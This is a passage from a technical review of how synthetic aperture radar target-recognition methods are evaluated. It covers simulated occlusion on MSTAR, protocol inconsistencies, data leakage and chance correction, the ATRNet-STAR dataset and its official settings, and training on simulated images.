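Balleri and colleagues recommend training and test sets with different depression angles, different backgrounds and mostly different configurations. This prevents a recogniser from scoring well by memorising the background, but a low score could then come from the angle, the background or the turret. Regrouping the sequences so that only the turret changed would give a cleaner articulation test. The database record includes no recognition results, and the files are under permanent embargo, so researchers have to ask for access.

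### Removing scattering centres from one side

An obstacle usually hides neighbouring parts of a vehicle together. If a tank backs into a line of trees, its rear disappears and its front remains visible. Jones and Bhanu (2001), in *Recognizing occluded objects in SAR images*, simulated this by editing the list of scattering centres. With the 40 strongest centres, for example, they simulated 70% occlusion by removing 28 in order from one side. They then added 28 points of random brightness at random positions within the vehicle's original bounding box to represent echoes from the obstacle. They repeated this from four directions, along and across the radar's line of sight.

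| Images | Points used | Share replaced | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four simulated vehicles | 40 | 60% | 98.6% |
| Four simulated vehicles | 10 to 50 | 80% to 90% | not much above 25% |
| Four simulated vehicles, turrets at 90° or missile raised | 20 | 30% | 69.8% |
| Four MSTAR vehicles | 40 | 70% | 99.7% |
| Four MSTAR vehicles | 10 to 50 | close to 90% | about 50% |

The four MSTAR vehicles were a BMP-2, a BTR-70, a T-72 and a ZSU-23-4, so guessing would score 25%. Accuracy in the last row is above 25% mainly because the recogniser almost never confused the ZSU-23-4 with anything else. With 20 or more points, accuracy on MSTAR began to fall sharply somewhere between 60% and 75% occlusion.

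The score of 99.7% at 70% occlusion is less impressive than it looks, because the test chips appear to be edited copies of the chips used to build the reference models. The ZSU-23-4 has 274 public chips at 15°, and occluding each one from four directions gives 1,096, the number in the test. The counts for the other three vehicles are also multiples of four, slightly below four times the number of their 15° chips. The reference models were also built from 15° chips, and the public release has no second set of chips for these vehicles at that angle.

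The vote totals fit this explanation. They lie just above $n(n-1)/2$, as they would if every remaining point matched its model. Two separately measured images would not agree so closely. The test therefore shows that a dozen undisturbed points out of 40 are enough to identify one of four vehicles. Jones and Bhanu also moved the points at random and found that the method tolerated shifts of about one pixel at up to 70% occlusion.

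The simulated vehicles with moved parts are a harder test because the points that remain have also changed. Replacing only 30% of the points on these vehicles reduced accuracy to 69.8%. The simpler method and the use of only 20 points contributed to the low score, but the same method was almost perfect up to 60% occlusion when the turrets pointed forward.

Unknown vehicles also limit performance. At 70% occlusion, a target's 12 remaining points give 66 votes, and with a threshold of 65 the recogniser rejected 237 of 243 BRDM-2 chips. Those BRDM-2s were also occluded. An unoccluded one would collect more votes, and rejecting it would take a threshold of about 200. A genuine target gets about 200 votes only when about half of its points are visible, so Jones and Bhanu put the practical limit near 50% occlusion.

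In one experiment they simulated an actual obstacle by placing a second tank, unknown to the recogniser, beside the T-80, 2.1 m away. They computed the combined echo at 360 azimuths, including the obstacle's own reflections and the waves that bounce between the two tanks. The recogniser identified the T-80 in 97.8% of the images, and in 96.1% of those with the other tank in front. Most failures came when the second tank stood broadside to the radar, directly in front of the T-80. The result covers one obstacle at one distance, but the simulation models the physics more completely than any edited chip does.

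*Recognition of Occluded Objects in SAR Images*, by Bhanu, Lin and Tian, approaches partial occlusion differently, using hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of sequences that can allow for missing or spurious points.

### Filling part of the chip with zeros

More recent researchers usually edit the image itself. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf describe the common protocol, in which researchers train on the ten-type set with one vehicle of each type, then test on 15° chips with 10% to 50% of the target occluded, in steps of 10%. They plot the results without listing the accuracies, and conclude that most categories of method perform well. They count scattering-centre methods, sparse representation, convolutional networks, compressive sensing and hand-designed features among the robust ones.

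Jones and Bhanu reported nearly perfect accuracy throughout this range for vehicles with no parts moved. However, the percentage of area hidden is not equivalent to the percentage of strongest points removed, because hiding half of a vehicle's area might remove a quarter of those points or three quarters, depending on which half is hidden.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *ATRNet-STAR* that researchers usually simulate occlusion by filling the hidden area with zeros. They object that real occlusion in their dataset looks different, and show examples in which buildings and trees shade vehicles or add their own echoes. They have an interest in this criticism because they offer their dataset as a replacement for MSTAR, but the geometry supports it.

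A block of zeros is most realistic when the obstacle is far from the vehicle. At a depression angle of 15°, a tree 10 m high casts a shadow 37 m long, so it can shadow a vehicle 30 m behind it while its own echo falls outside the chip. The shadowed pixels would still not be zero, because the receiver adds noise, and the shadow's edge would be blurred. The radar's line of sight turns by about 3° while it gathers the image, which moves the shadow of an object 30 m away by about 1.6 m, or five resolution cells.

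Setting a block of pixels to zero is a poor way to simulate an obstacle close to the target. A wall 2 m high and 3 m in front of a tank blocks the beam to everything below about 1.2 m on the near side but leaves the turret in view. Because of layover, echoes from the turret can fall on the same pixels as echoes from lower parts nearer the radar. Zeroing those pixels removes both sets of echoes, while the wall would remove only those from the lower parts. The wall also produces a bright echo of its own, and its shadow may merge with the tank's, hiding the shape of the tank's shadow.

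An object can interfere with a radar image without blocking the radar's view of the target. The top of a 10 m tree standing 2.7 m behind a vehicle is as far from the radar as the ground under the vehicle, so their echoes fall in the same pixels. Jones and Bhanu note that treetops can produce peaks as strong as those of the target at many azimuths. Their random points are a crude simulation of this interference, which zeros do not simulate at all.

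Edited chips also keep the vehicle in the centre, whereas a real pre-screener would tend to centre the chip on the visible part. If half of a seven-metre tank is hidden at one end, the middle of the visible half is 1.75 m from the middle of the tank, or nearly six resolution cells. That offset alone could make Jones and Bhanu's recogniser fail, because it ignores any shift of more than five pixels.

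### Added noise and coarser resolution

Two other common tests also start from ordinary 15° chips. For the noise test, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list signal-to-noise ratios of 10, 5, 0, −5 and −10 decibels. At −10 decibels, the noise has ten times the power of the signal. Combining sparse representation with scattering centres gave the highest accuracy, but the leading methods scored almost the same.

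It matters where the noise is added, because a real receiver adds it to the radar signal before the software calculates brightness. Adding Gaussian noise to a finished magnitude image can make some pixels negative, which no radar would record. The original chip also already contains noise, so the stated signal-to-noise ratio accounts only for the noise the researcher added.

The resolution test coarsens the chips from 0.3 m to 0.7 m in steps of 0.1 m. A vehicle that covers 270 cells at 0.3 m covers only about 50 at 0.7 m. Most methods in the survey still score around 95%, and one convolutional network reaches 100%.

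A researcher can edit a stored image quite faithfully to match a radar with less bandwidth and a shorter flight path. Such a radar records a smaller part of the same data, so the researcher can convert the stored magnitude and phase to frequencies and discard the outer part. Blurring the magnitude image is less accurate because it only averages the brightness of echoes that now share a cell, when they should reinforce or cancel each other.

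### Why measured examples are scarce

Editing an image takes almost no effort, whereas measuring a new turret position means circling the vehicle again at every depression angle of interest. Researchers have also given little attention to the few articulated chips that exist. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf include articulation in their definition of extended conditions, but it is not among the five extended tests they found most often in the literature: depression angle, version variants, noise, occlusion and resolution.

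Occlusion is harder to measure because the result depends on the obstacle's height, material and distance as well as on the vehicle. In 2001 Jones and Bhanu found no accepted way to describe or simulate it. They knew of limited radar data on vehicles in revetments (protective earth banks) and behind walls. People in the MSTAR programme had used these data, but the programme had not released them for unrestricted use. Wissinger and colleagues, who worked on the programme's recogniser, reported using shadows to propose targets with up to 30% of their width hidden.

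Heavy occlusion also makes targets hard to label. Liu and colleagues knew where they had parked their vehicles and had optical pictures of the scenes, but they still could not label some heavily occluded targets, so the most hidden vehicles are missing from their dataset too.

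## Why scores from different protocols are hard to compare

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf surveyed recognisers tested on MSTAR and counted over 17 versions of the standard test, which use either ten target types or three, and over 33 extended tests. Early papers from the MSTAR programme had defined both kinds of test, but later researchers kept inventing new combinations of types and individual vehicles. The survey could therefore compare methods only on the few combinations that many papers share. Liu and colleagues similarly say that non-standard protocols impede objective comparison of algorithms on MSTAR and two ship datasets.

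### Choices that change the score

A recogniser has more ways to be wrong when there are more types to choose from. As a crude model, suppose the correct type beats each rival with probability $p$, independently of the other rivals. Accuracy with $K$ types is then $p^{K-1}$. For $p = 0.999$, this is 99.8% with three types and 99.1% with ten. The effect is much larger on a hard test. The median score of 74.4% in the three-type test at 45° corresponds to $p = 0.863$, which would give 26% with ten types. The true figure would probably be higher, because when the correct type loses to one rival on a chip, it often loses to several, but a three-type score is not enough to determine how much higher.

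The choice of serial numbers affects what a test measures, and the test's name can be misleading. Wise and colleagues label each vehicle in the public data as nominal, a configuration variant, a version variant or both kinds of variant. Their labels for the two main variant tests are as follows.

| Test | Nominal | Configuration only | Version only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven vehicles | BMP-2 9566 and C21 | T-72 812 | T-72 A05, A07 and A10 | T-72 A04 |
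| Five vehicles | T-72 S7 | none | T-72 A64 | T-72 A32, A62 and A63 |

Each test mixes the two kinds of variant, so neither "standard" nor "extended" describes it accurately. The variants' labels are also a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 scored lowest on the tank S7, which is labelled nominal, like the tank in the training set.

Chip size also varies. The vehicle chips in the public release measure between 128 and 193 pixels a side, and researchers often crop them to 128, 88, 80 or 64. Many do so to remove the background, but Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf point out that the smaller chips may still contain some of it. Shaya approximated cropping by setting everything outside the central 64 × 64 pixels to zero in both training and testing, which lowered ConvNeXt's standard score from 99.1% to 98.5%. That difference, about 19 of 3,203 chips, is larger than the gap between A-ConvNets and FEC,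 two methods published four years apart. Resizing chips instead of cropping them helps reveal the vehicle type if chip size varies with type, because resizing shrinks vehicles from large chips more than those from small ones.

Researchers also prepare the pixel values in different ways. In *SAR-ATR Using EO-based Deep Networks*, Kreucher trained more than thirty networks, most of them designed for ordinary photographs, on simulated chips and tested them on measured ones, using six kinds of preprocessing. Pixel values in a radar image typically span a factor of 10,000 or more, so with plain scaling to between 0 and 1, a few very bright pixels dominate the training. Keeping the 400 brightest of a chip's 16,384 pixels and rounding them to six levels generally gave better results. If a paper uses this preprocessing for its own network and plain scaling for an older one, some of the apparent improvement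 may come from the preprocessing.

Augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training chips, can raise a score in the same way. Applying it to the test set can also make a score look more precise than it is. Ten shifted copies of each of the 2,425 test chips make 24,250 images, and the usual formula would then give a confidence interval about a third as wide, even though the radar measured only 2,425 chips.

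Scores also depend on the amount of training data. On the standard test of ATRNet-STAR, Shaya's ConvNeXt scored 90.8% after training on at most 800 chips of each type. Liu and colleagues report 96.0% for a ConvNeXt trained on all the data.

### Tuning on test chips with known labels

Researchers who look at the test score before settling the chip size, training length or threshold for answering "unknown" are tuning on the test set, perhaps without meaning to. This can raise the score more on hard tests, where scores vary more by chance. Suppose twenty variants of a method all have a true accuracy of 74.4% on the 909 chips at 45°, and their errors are independent. The expected best score would be about 77.1%, enough to move the method from the middle of the survey's 18 methods to fifth place. Real variants share many of their errors, so the gain would usually be smaller.

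The honest alternative is to tune on a validation set taken from the training chips, as Shaya does. This works well for the standard test, but on an extended test the validation chips do not contain the new condition. Scores at 17° can be a poor guide to scores at 30°, as they were for Rainey and colleagues' networks. A developer might reasonably tune on the 30° chips and then report a single result at 45°. This would still test an unfamiliar angle, provided the paper describes the 30° chips as development data.

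Machine-learning researchers call these faults data leakage. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) summarises a review by Kapoor and Narayanan, who found leakage in at least 294 papers across 17 disciplines, often with overoptimistic results. One of their categories is test samples that are not independent of the training samples. A random split of MSTAR chips from neighbouring azimuths fits this category. Another category is the use of illegitimate features, such as the ground under a vehicle.

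### Correcting for chance

Guessing gives 33% with three types and 2.5% with forty. To allow for this, suppose a recogniser knows the answer for a share $s$ of the chips and guesses evenly among $K$ types for the rest. Its accuracy is $a = s + (1-s)/K$, and solving for $s$ gives

$$s=\frac{a-1/K}{1-1/K}$$

The result is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

| Accuracy | Number of types | Corrected for chance |
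|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 0.989 |
| 98% | 3 | 0.970 |
| 74.4% | 3 | 0.62 |
| 43.1% | 40 | 0.42 |

The median score at 45° is 31 points higher than a score of 43.1% on forty target types, the number of types in ATRNet-STAR. After correction, the difference falls to 20 points.

The formula cannot correct for how similar the types are. If ten types form five pairs of near-identical vehicles, a recogniser that always finds the right pair but has to guess between the two vehicles in it would score 50%, or 0.44 after correction. On a test with three types from three different pairs, the same recogniser would score 100%, or 1.0 after correction.

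The correction also assumes that the test has equal numbers of each type. The three-type test at 45° does, with 303 chips of each vehicle, but the seven-vehicle test does not, because 76% of its chips show T-72s. A program that labeled every chip "T-72" would score 76% without using the images. Correcting for four possible answers changes this to 0.68, which is higher than the corrected median at 45°. Averaging the accuracy for each type avoids this problem, since the program would get 100% on T-72s and 0% on BMP-2s, for an average of 50%.

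### From 99% to 98%

If a paper reports 99% on the ten-type standard test and 98% on the three-type test at 30°, the one-point difference does not measure the effect of the larger change of angle, because the tests also differ in other ways. The three-type test omits seven types, including the T-72, BMP-2 and BTR-70, which probably cause many of the errors on the standard test. It also has three possible answers instead of ten, and its training set has 896 chips instead of 2,747.

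The true effect of the angle could be larger or smaller than one point. If all the errors on the standard test involve the seven missing types, the recogniser might score 100% on the other three at 15°, and 98% at 30° would then be a fall of two points. If training on a third as many chips had already reduced accuracy at 15° to 98%, there would be no fall. Correcting both scores for chance gives a fall of 1.9 points, but the correction does not account for which types are missing or how many chips the network trained on.

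A researcher can easily obtain the missing baseline by taking the network trained on the three types at 17° and testing it on the 822 chips of the same vehicles at 15°. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf include a 15° test in their description of the depression-angle protocol, so papers that follow it in full already have this baseline.

### A matched comparison

To measure one factor's effect fairly, a researcher keeps the network, target types, training chips and preprocessing the same and changes only that factor in the test set. The researcher also repeats the training with several random seeds, which set the network's starting values and the order of its training chips. Rainey and colleagues' 50 networks differed widely at 30°, so a single run can be very misleading. Kreucher trained each network 100 times, for 60 rounds each time, and reported the average and spread of the final scores. Fixing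 the number of rounds also avoids stopping at whichever round happens to suit the test chips.

Shaya's experiment on depression angle is a good example of matching when the factor is in the training set. It covers all 14 ways of choosing one, two or three training angles from the four in ATRNet-STAR, with three seeds each. Every network trained and validated on 230 chips per type, divided equally among its angles, so adding an angle never added data. A network trained only at 30° scored 71.0% at 45°. When half of its chips came from 15° instead, it scored 63.9%. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 1.5 points, so the seven-point difference is unlikely to be luck. If Shaya had added the 15° chips without removing any 30° chips, the extra data might have hidden the disadvantage of the more distant angle.

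This experiment still lacks results for each type. Shaya reports that macro-F1, which weights every type equally, agrees with accuracy to within one to three points. But with forty types that have similar numbers of test samples, one type could fail completely and both scores would fall by about 2.5 points and still agree.

Changing one factor at a time also misses cases where two changes do more damage together than their separate effects would suggest. Wang and colleagues' result for tank A64, which their network often mistook for a 2S1 at 30°, may be one of these. The public data allow a direct check:

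1. Train one network on T-72 A64 and another on T-72 132, using 232 chips of the tank at 17° in each case. Give both networks the same chips of the 2S1, BRDM-2 and ZSU-23-4.
2. Test both networks on A64 at 15° and at 30°.
3. Compare the two networks at each angle. If the disadvantage of training on 132 is greater at 30°, the new tank and the new angle make each other worse.

Both networks sort the same test chips into the same four classes. But the two tanks probably stood on different ground, so any effect of the ground would show up in the results as an effect of the tank.

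### The programme's own evaluations

The MSTAR programme spent significant resources on regular evaluations that were independent of development. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) sets out principles from three years of these evaluations. It covers how to choose test conditions, define scores and develop evaluation tools, and relates these to the programme's goals. It also discusses how to assess "extensibility and scalability", which presumably mean how well a recogniser handles conditions outside its training data and a longer list of targets.

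Later work on the public data still explores new conditions, but the testing is much less independent. The person who designs a recogniser usually also chooses the protocol, holds the test labels, runs the test and decides which results to publish. The tests still use ten target types or fewer, so they provide little evidence about scalability. Many papers report only overall accuracy, whereas El-Darymli and colleagues want designers to estimate a system's limits across a range of operating conditions. They acknowledge that this is difficult, because estimates from data fail in situations the data do not represent, and estimates from theory depend on simplifying assumptions.

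Wise and colleagues' test software restored some of the discipline of earlier testing. It supplies one chip at a time, removes the true answer from the file's header, and waits for the recogniser's response before revealing whether the chip contained a target. It comes with ten fixed missions of 120 chips each. Under the instructions, users should not exploit the site, time and location that remain in the header, but they have all the data, so they must be trusted to comply. Even with fixed missions, Wise and colleagues warn against comparing scores from samples of very different sizes, because part of their performance measure is biased in small samples.

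The software did not replace the usual tests. By January 2004, about five months after its release, 41 people had downloaded it from the Air Force site and a second site had recorded 295 downloads, but Wise and colleagues knew of only two forthcoming papers that used it.

### Sequestered labels and fixed splits

An evaluator can prevent tuning on the test set by keeping its labels or images secret. A US defence working group proposed this for target recognition in general. *Problem set guidelines to facilitate ATR research, development, and performance assessments* (Merle, Reynolds and colleagues, 2002) describes packages with one part for development, one for self-testing and one kept secret for assessment by the government. Each package would also specify the required experiments and the method of analysis, which would limit the number of different protocols in use.

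A secret test set is expensive. MSTAR's labels have been public since the 1990s, so a secret test needs new measurements or old ones that the Air Force never released. Someone also has to store the data and run other people's software for years. Researchers cannot inspect the images their method misclassified, which makes it harder to learn from the result. The evaluator has to limit the number of attempts, because a developer who receives a score after every small change can tune on a secret test set almost as well as on a public one.

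Restricting access to a whole dataset, as Balleri and colleagues do with their scale-model images, means that fewer people can check a published result.

Fixed splits take less work. Liu and colleagues published seven official experimental settings for ATRNet-STAR, along with results for 15 methods and a shared code library. Other researchers have begun to use the settings. *SAR-GTR* (2025), for example, presents a recogniser based on scattering centres and adopts all seven. Because the labels are public, fixed splits don't prevent researchers from tuning on the test chips.

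Any flaw in the design of a fixed split also affects every study that uses it. The official standard test of ATRNet-STAR randomly assigns 70% of the chips to training and 30% to testing, which can put near-duplicates from neighbouring azimuths in both sets. Correcting this creates another protocol, whose scores are hard to compare with the official ones.

Even studies that use the same data split can train the networks differently. On the official test that changes the scene, Liu and colleagues reported scores of 19.5% for SARATR-X and 16.5% for ConvNeXt. Shaya used the same training and test chips but different training settings, and ConvNeXt scored higher, with 22.8% against 16.8% for SARATR-X.

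## Test sets that also change scene, viewing direction and sensor

The ATRNet-STAR dataset is varied enough that researchers can leave a kind of scene, most azimuths, a frequency band or a polarisation out of training. The best methods score about 96% on its main standard test. Their accuracy falls by around ten percentage points when the band or polarisation is new, and by more than half when the scene, depression angle or azimuth is new.

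### What ATRNet-STAR contains

Liu and colleagues had a Beijing company use a drone-mounted radar to collect data on 40 types of civilian vehicle, from mini cars to buses and heavy trucks. The drone flew polygonal paths around each scene at heights of 120 to 400 m, giving depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. On flat ground, the radar would be only 350 to 600 m from the vehicles.

The radar works in X band at 9.6 GHz (a wavelength of 3.1 cm), like MSTAR's, and in Ku band at 14.6 GHz (2.1 cm). It sends and receives both horizontally (H) and vertically (V) polarised waves, so each view gives four images: HH, HV, VH and VV. The resolution is 0.12 to 0.15 m, about twice as fine as MSTAR's.

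| Scene | Types | Bands | Azimuth interval | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 40 | X | 5° | 83,465 |
| Factory | 40 | X and Ku | 30° | 63,597 |
| Sandstone | 40 | X and Ku | 30° | 30,720 |
| Woodland | 11 | X and Ku | 30° | 8,094 |
| Bare soil | 11 | X and Ku | 30° | 8,448 |
| **Total** | | | | **194,324** |

The total is thirteen times MSTAR's 14,557 vehicle chips, but it includes nearly every image in both slant-range and ground-range versions, and each view in four polarisations. The 30,720 sandstone images, for example, come from 3,840 views (forty types at four depression angles, twelve azimuths and two bands), each in four polarisations and two formats. The whole dataset has about 24,300 views, 1.7 times as many as MSTAR. It is still far more varied, because those views cover four times as many types and every type appears at all four depression angles.

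### The seven official settings

Two of the settings are standard tests and five are extended ones. The counts below are for ground-range images.

| Setting | Training images | Test images | Number in training | Number in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 40 types | random 70% | the other 30% | 68,091 | 29,284 |
| Standard, 50 types | random sample, plus MSTAR | random sample, plus MSTAR | 18,071 | 17,603 |
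| Scene | sandstone, bare soil | city, factory, woodland | 19,584 | 77,791 |
| Depression | 15° | 30°, 45°, 60° | 24,361 | 73,014 |
| Azimuth | 0° to 60° | 60° to 360° | 18,636 | 78,739 |
| Band (without the city) | X | Ku | 27,711 | 27,763 |
| Polarisation | HH | HV, VH, VV | 24,361 | 73,014 |

The 50-type test adds MSTAR's ten types. Its totals exactly match those from adding 360 chips of each civilian type to the 3,671 training chips and 3,203 test chips of the larger MSTAR standard test.

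### Scores by setting

Liu and colleagues tested ten classifiers. The journal version of 2026 has the same scores as the first release of January 2025.

| Setting | Best score | Best method | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 40 types | 96.4% | SARATR-X | 96.0% | 96.4% |
| Standard, 50 types | 85.2% | SARATR-X | 81.6% | 85.2% |
| Band | 89.2% | SARATR-X | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| Polarisation | 84.6% | SARATR-X | 83.1% | 84.6% |
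| Depression | 43.1% | ConvNeXt | 43.1% | 39.9% |
| Scene | 33.6% | HDANet | 16.5% | 19.5% |
| Azimuth | 29.0% | ViT | 21.1% | 26.4% |

The standard score predicts performance on the hardest tests poorly. ViT, a plain transformer, has the lowest score of the ten on the 40-type standard test (76.4%) and the highest on new azimuths. HDANet is fifth on the standard test (89.1%) but first on new scenes. It learns to mark the vehicle's area in the image as well as identify its type, which probably helps it ignore unfamiliar ground.

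ConvNeXt's accuracy falls to 63.2% at a depression angle of 30°, 45.1% at 45° and 21.3% at 60°. In a ground-range image taken at 60°, layover shifts the roof of a 1.5 m high car by 2.6 m, which is more than the car's width.

Accuracy falls much more at 30° on ATRNet-STAR than on MSTAR, where most methods still reach about 98% after a similar change of angle. Several differences between the datasets could contribute. ATRNet-STAR has forty classes instead of three or four, and its resolution is finer, so the same movement of a bright spot covers about twice as many cells. Its training views are also much sparser than MSTAR's, which are about a degree apart.

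Nearly every classifier scores lower in woodland than in the other two new scenes. SARATR-X scores 2.7% there, where guessing among forty types would give 2.5%, and ConvNeXt scores 4.2%. HDANet scores 27.6%, and two networks that use the image's phase as well as its magnitude score 20.2% and 26.3%. Liu and colleagues conclude that phase helps to separate vehicles from clutter. Both networks do badly when the depression angle or polarisation changes, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the sensitivity of phase to those conditions.

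The azimuth results have a pattern that the average of 29.0% hides.

| Test azimuths | ConvNeXt | ViT | SARATR-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° to 120° | 26.2% | 34.4% | 28.9% |
| 120° to 180° | 13.5% | 26.4% | 22.8% |
| 180° to 240° | 19.9% | 20.8% | 23.0% |
| 240° to 300° | 10.6% | 20.3% | 12.3% |
| 300° to 360° | 36.6% | 44.4% | 46.7% |

All ten classifiers do best between 300° and 360°. Vehicles are nearly symmetrical from left to right, so the view from 330° is roughly a mirror image of the view from 30°, which is in the training set. The sector from 60° to 120° also borders the training views, but it includes the broadside view, whose mirror image is not in the training set. Nine of the ten do better between 180° and 240°, directly opposite the training views, than in the sectors on either side of it. Turning a vehicle end to end leaves its outline along the same line in the image. The networks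 therefore seem to rely partly on overall shape, which changes less in a half turn than the individual bright spots do.

Detectors, which have to find the vehicle in the image as well as name it, show the same division. Liu and colleagues scored six detectors by average precision, counting a box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half. The best scores are 95.5% on the 40-type standard test, 87.5% when the radar band changes and 75.3% when the polarisation changes, but 37.2% when the scene changes, 33.5% when the depression angle changes and 28.7% when the azimuth changes.

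### Why angle and scene do more damage than band and polarisation

Changing the band or polarisation alters the strength of each echo and the interference between echoes that share a pixel, but the bright spots stay in roughly the same places and the shadow keeps its shape. A new depression angle moves the spots by different amounts, and a new azimuth replaces many of them. Liu and colleagues add that a change of angle alters the clutter and changes which nearby objects hide the vehicle or overlap with it.

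The design of the tests also makes changes of band and polarisation easier to handle than the other changes. A VV test image normally has an HH partner in the training set that shows the same vehicle from the same direction, on the same ground and probably from the same pass of the drone. A Ku-band test image has an X-band partner from the same direction in the same scene. Images in the depression and azimuth tests have no such partners. A network that has learned something about the ground around each vehicle can still use it when the band or polarisation changes, but not when the scene changes.

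Scores within the polarisation test fit this explanation. After training on HH, SARATR-X scores 87.5% on VV and about 83% on HV and VH. A flat plate facing the radar, or an upright corner, returns most of its echo in the polarisation it received, so the HV and VH images lose more of the bright spots found in the HH training images.

The scene test also changes the azimuth, which makes its result harder to interpret. The training images show each vehicle only every 30°, while the city images are 5° apart, so a city view can be up to 15° from the nearest training azimuth, enough to replace many scattering centres. However, the factory images are also 30° apart, and the factory scores are no better overall. HDANet scores 34.3% in the factory and 33.7% in the city, and SARATR-X scores 18.4% and 20.4%. If the factory azimuths match the training ones, the gaps in azimuth explain little of the fall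 in scores, and most of it comes from the surroundings.

### How much of each fall comes from less training data

The extended settings train on 27% to 41% as many images as the 40-type standard test, which would reduce accuracy even if nothing else changed. But the depression and polarisation tests both have 24,361 training images, and their best scores are 43.1% and 84.6%, so lack of data cannot explain the 41-point gap between them. The identical counts may be a copying error, since the slant-range versions have 22,206 and 24,246 images, but that difference is too small to matter.

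Liu and colleagues also trained on smaller and smaller shares of the 50-type training set. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of images. The two standard tests can give a rough slope for that line. SARATR-X scores 96.4% with about 1,702 images of each type. On the 50-type test it scores 85.2%, and if it identifies 99% of the MSTAR chips, it identifies about 82.1% of the civilian ones, with 360 training images of each type. For $n$ training images per type, the line through these two points is

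$$a(n)=96.4-9.2\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1702}{n}\right)$$

where $a$ is the expected accuracy in per cent. The table compares this with what SARATR-X actually scored.

| Setting | Training images per type | Expected from size alone | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band | 693 | 88% | 89.2% | +1 |
| Polarisation | 609 | 87% | 84.6% | −2 |
| Depression | 609 | 87% | 39.9% | −47 |
| Azimuth | 466 | 84% | 26.4% | −58 |
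| Scene | 490 | 85% | 19.5% | −65 |

On this estimate, the smaller training set accounts for nearly all of the fall for band and polarisation, and for 9 to 12 percentage points of the much larger falls for depression, azimuth and scene. The expected values could easily be wrong by several percentage points, and are more likely to be too low than too high, because the line is drawn through only two data points and the 50-type test has ten extra types that can be confused. The same calculation for ConvNeXt gives 87% at 800 images of each type, below the 90.8% that Shaya measured, although Shaya also used different training settings.

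The HH training set includes almost every view in the dataset once, while the 15° training set has about a quarter of the views in four polarisations each, so a similar number of images covers far fewer views. A developer who can fly at only one depression angle would face the same limit, so the loss is partly a real effect of the missing angles. More azimuths at 15° might recover some of it, but the official settings do not test that.

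### A baseline raised by the random split

The score of 96.4% is itself probably too high as a baseline. If Liu and colleagues assigned images to training and testing independently, the four polarisations of one view often landed on both sides. A test image has three partners, and each has a 30% chance of being in the test set too. The chance that none of the three is in the training set is

$$0.3^3 = 0.027$$

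So about 97% of the test images would have at least one matching training image of the same vehicle in the same position. In the polarisation test, SARATR-X identifies 84.6% of the test images after training only on HH, which shows how useful these matching images are.

Keeping all four polarisations of a view together would remove this advantage. It would lower the baseline and so make every fall smaller, but even a baseline of 80% would be far above the scores for scene, depression and azimuth.

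The same forty vehicle types appear in the 40-type standard test and in all the extended ones, so the similarity between types cannot by itself cause accuracy to fall. It can make a fall larger, because a small change in the image is enough to make one mini car look like another. Liu and colleagues sort the types into 21 subclasses and four broad classes but score only the exact type, so mistaking one mini car for another counts the same as mistaking it for a bus. Scoring the same answers by subclass would show how many of the errors are confusions within a subclass. Until someone does that, the size of these falls is a poor guide to what would happen with tanks and armoured carriers.

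### Vehicles away from the centre of the chip

ATRNet-STAR's chips have a random offset, so the vehicle is rarely in the centre, where it is in MSTAR. Liu and colleagues took this idea from an older dataset made by QinetiQ, a British defence company. They report that it has 4,006 images of nine vehicle types, with off-centre targets and stronger clutter. In 2004, Schumacher and Rosenbach compared recognition results on the QinetiQ dataset with those on public MSTAR data.

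The QinetiQ images, like MSTAR's, are X-band with a resolution of 0.3 m, so the comparison comes fairly close to changing the surroundings without changing the radar. However, the two sets differ in their vehicles as well as in position and clutter, and any of these could cause a difference in score. Other researchers cannot easily separate these effects because the QinetiQ images are not openly available.

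The offsets in ATRNet-STAR apply to both training and test images. They make the task harder in all seven settings, but none uses centred vehicles for training and off-centre ones for testing.

### Training on simulated images

For a recogniser trained only on simulated images, measured chips change the scene, vehicle and imaging process at once. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a larger scale than Rainey and colleagues, whose networks averaged 78.9% on measured chips at familiar angles.

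Camus and colleagues used two simulators that simplify the physics differently. MOCEM searches a computer model of the vehicle for shapes known to give strong echoes, such as plates and corners, and calculates each echo with a formula. Salsa traces rays as they bounce around the vehicle, up to five times in this study, and adds up what returns. They expected each simulator to make up for some of the other's errors.

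1. They took one ready-made model of each of the ten MSTAR types from the internet, and assigned general-purpose materials to its surfaces. They did not adjust the models to match the real vehicles.
2. They simulated each type at depression angles of 16°, 17° and 18°, every half degree around the circle. That makes 2,160 images of each type per simulator, or 43,200 in all.
3. During training, they varied the resolution, clutter, noise and position of the vehicle at random in every image, and removed some of the brightest points.
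4. They tested the networks on measured MSTAR chips at 15°, including the extra BMP-2s and T-72s.

Training on images from both simulators together gave almost 88% accuracy. If the test used all 3,203 chips of the larger standard test, that is about 390 errors. Shaya's ConvNeXt, trained on measured chips, scored 99.1% on that test, or about 29 errors. The networks differ, but most of the 11-point gap probably comes from the simulated training images.

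The lower score is also clearer evidence that the network recognises the vehicle, because the random clutter in the training images contains no clue to the vehicle's type, unlike the ground in MSTAR's own training chips. However, Camus and colleagues copied the MSTAR sensor's resolution and noise level into their simulation, and a developer would need the same information about any other radar.

Earlier scores vary widely, mainly because the tests differ.

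- Delhommé and colleagues trained on MOCEM images alone and reached almost 71% on MSTAR.
- Cha and colleagues trained a network to make simulated images look more like measured ones, but their classifier reached only 55%.
- Two groups, one of them led by Camus, did the same with a generative network and reached almost 95%. This needs measured images to learn from, and Camus's group found that it did not work for vehicle types missing from those images.
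- Inkawhich and colleagues reached almost 95% on SAMPLE, the Air Force's set of matched simulated and measured images, without using any measured images in training.

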